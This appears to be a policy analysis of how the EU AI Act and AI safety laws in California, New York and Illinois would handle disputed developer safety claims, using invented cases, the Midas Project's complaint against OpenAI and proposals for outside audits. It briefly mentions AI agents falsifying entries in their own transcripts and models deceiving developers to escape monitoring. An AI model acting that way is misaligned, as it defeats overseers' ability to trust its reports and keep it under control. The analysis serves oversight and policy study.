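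Catastrophic risk here means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. This definition excludes sexualised images of the kind Grok produced, which the EU has banned separately, and biased hospital scores.

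New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit.

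| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who can seek a fine | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
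| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face an EU fine of up to €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the accounts of such a company, which takes in €1 million every 26 minutes. The attorney general could allege several violations, but even a hundred maximum penalties would total only $100 million. An amendment cut New York's penalties to a tenth of their original levels, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

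The maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, and must keep the fine proportionate. A state lawsuit could hurt a company more than the penalty itself, by bringing internal documents into court or worrying investors.

### Invented case one: a conclusion that does not follow from the data

Suppose a system card describes a trial in which 18 of 40 novices completed a laboratory task with a new model's help, compared with 10 of 40 who had only the internet. The difference is not statistically significant, so the developer concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. A reviewer who has only the system card calculates that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 40 percentage points, so the trial is also compatible with a very large effect.

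The reviewer can publish this calculation and send it to California's attorney general, the only person who may sue for penalties under SB 53. The developer would probably reply that it had followed the convention for statistical significance and that its conclusion was honest and reasonable. This defence might well succeed, because scientists often make the same mistake.

It would be weaker if the developer repeated the claim in its next system card after receiving the calculation, and weaker still if internal messages showed that the company's own statisticians had objected. A reviewer with only public documents would not know about such messages, but a lawsuit might uncover them.

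SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the attorney general to answer a complaint, and it doesn't require a developer to correct a system card when someone finds a mistake in it.

From January 2027, the reviewer could also complain to the attorneys general of New York and Illinois. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider further publication requirements. The office might, for example, require developers to report confidence intervals, which would make this sort of mistake easier to see.

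In the EU, the scientific panel would need a reason to suspect a concrete risk, and a bad argument for safety does not show that a model is dangerous. The Commission could still ask the developer for the full trial data and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading reply, but this ground for a fine does not cover a public system card.

Companies that build products on a model can complain about it to the Commission's AI Office. Other reviewers can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

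### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

A real dispute in February 2026 closely resembled this case. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the complaint as a possible first test of the law.

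OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work on its own for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

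The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked that ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

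Unlike the invented case, the complaint is about whether OpenAI followed its own framework. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their frameworks as well as for misleading the public, but its good-faith exception covers only statements, so OpenAI's sincere belief that it had complied might not protect it. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and then whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy that OpenAI said it lacked. The Midas Project's point about the earlier model makes OpenAI's confidence look doubtful, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

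If a court accepted ambiguity as a defence, developers would have an incentive to write vague frameworks. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

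The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Invented case two: an evaluator's evidence disappears

Suppose an evaluator spends two months embedded at an AI developer and concludes that an unreleased model has probably passed the developer's threshold for automated research. The developer disagrees. It lets the evaluator publish this conclusion but redacts most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report in November 2026.

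SB 53 allows developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But these rules apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which does not clearly include the evaluators' conclusions. The rules may not cover a voluntary report about an unreleased model. If they don't, the contract between the developer and the evaluator would determine what the public sees.

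Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that left out the evaluator's disagreement might be misleading the state, but it could argue that faster research is not one of the catastrophic risks the law lists. The summaries are confidential, so the evaluator would probably never learn what the developer wrote.

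An evaluator who went to the authorities would have uncertain protection. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to manage these risks, or using contracts to silence them. An embedded evaluator usually works for someone other than the developer, so these protections probably would not apply. The Illinois law has similar wording, and the amended New York law has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower rules, which cover reports of AI Act violations, also protect people who work for a company's contractors.

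Illinois law would help somewhat from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the yearly auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published with redactions under the law. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, which include a ban on misleading statements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report and send it to the state.

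However, the developer can redact both the public copy and the copy it sends to the state. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can redact that too. The law also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one. The auditor may be the only outsider to see both the company's claim and all the evidence.

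The Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand the redacted material directly and fine a developer that refuses. The AI Act protects trade secrets by requiring officials to keep them confidential. Even without the evidence, officials could use the evaluator's published conclusion to decide what to ask for. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so the developer could argue that a model used only by its own researchers is outside the Commission's authority.

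### Invented case three: a government test contradicts the developer

Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points. The developer declares that its new model falls below this threshold and releases it. A government institute then runs a trial with 400 novices. With the model, 80 of 200 succeed, compared with 30 of 200 without it. The increase is 25 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 17 to 33), so the institute has good evidence that the model is over the threshold.

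This finding gives the EU's scientific panel a much better reason to issue an alert, because it concerns the danger itself. The Commission could then test the model through an API or with access to the source code. If the results raised serious and substantiated concern, it could request that the developer add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It could first discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offered legally binding. A developer that ignored a request could be fined up to the 3 per cent limit.

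The Act sets no deadline for the panel or the Commission, which might take months to repeat a test the institute had already done. The institute also has no formal role if it is outside the EU, though the panel could use its results.

In California, the institute's finding would not prove that the developer's original statement was unlawful, because the developer might have believed it on reasonable grounds. If the developer kept making the statement after seeing the institute's results, it would need a good answer to them, such as evidence that the institute had tested a version without the safeguards that customers get.

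The developer might also breach its own framework if it kept selling the model without the stronger safeguards, depending on the framework's wording. A framework might require the safeguards when the model reaches the threshold, or only when the developer decides that it has. Under the second wording, the developer could reject the institute's result, and the attorney general would have to find another ground, such as a misleading statement.

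The 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines would not apply, because a test result isn't a "critical safety incident" under the state laws. An incident must involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents came closer to this definition than any test score could, because they falsified entries in their own transcripts.

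The state laws also have no equivalent of the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn. An attorney general could seek a penalty of about a million dollars, but the model could stay on sale unless another law offered a stronger remedy.

### What formal audits would change

In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would examine a company's models, how it protects them and how it makes decisions. They might need training records, computing power figures and interviews with staff. Companies could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

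The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they can give. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They write that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

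These audits would make the biggest difference in the second case. The auditor would publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. California or Illinois could then see whether the evidence supported the evaluator or the developer, without the public learning how the company trains its models. The auditor would also state the report's assurance level, so readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust.

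An audit could also help in the first case if it took place before the system card came out. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company had selected, so they might insist on a larger trial. In the third case, the institute already has its measurement, but nobody has both the power and the willingness to act on it. Brundage and colleagues want new reviews after major events, and want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Under those rules, a developer could not keep citing an old audit after the institute had published its measurement.

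One objection to outside audits is their cost. METR's autumn 2026 review of Anthropic took about half a year's work for one person. A full audit of a company would need more people, but a developer with revenue above $500 million could afford it, and smaller developers are exempt from Illinois' audit requirement. A less visible problem is that the company's own safety researchers would have to spend time answering the auditors' questions instead of making models safer.

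Protecting secrets is a more serious problem, because every extra person with access could leak information or become a target for spies. Illinois lets developers make auditors work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for the most dangerous details, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a complicated criticism. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to security testers hired to break into their systems. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would need care, since AI agents made mistakes when they helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

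There may also be too few qualified auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. California dropped the requirement from the final law, while Illinois requires audits two years earlier than that draft would have. Brundage and colleagues warn that rapid growth could turn audits into a box-ticking exercise. They propose accrediting auditors and creating a supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

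Illinois also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The law does not define financial interest. The term plainly covers owning shares, but a court might have to decide whether it also covers a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic.
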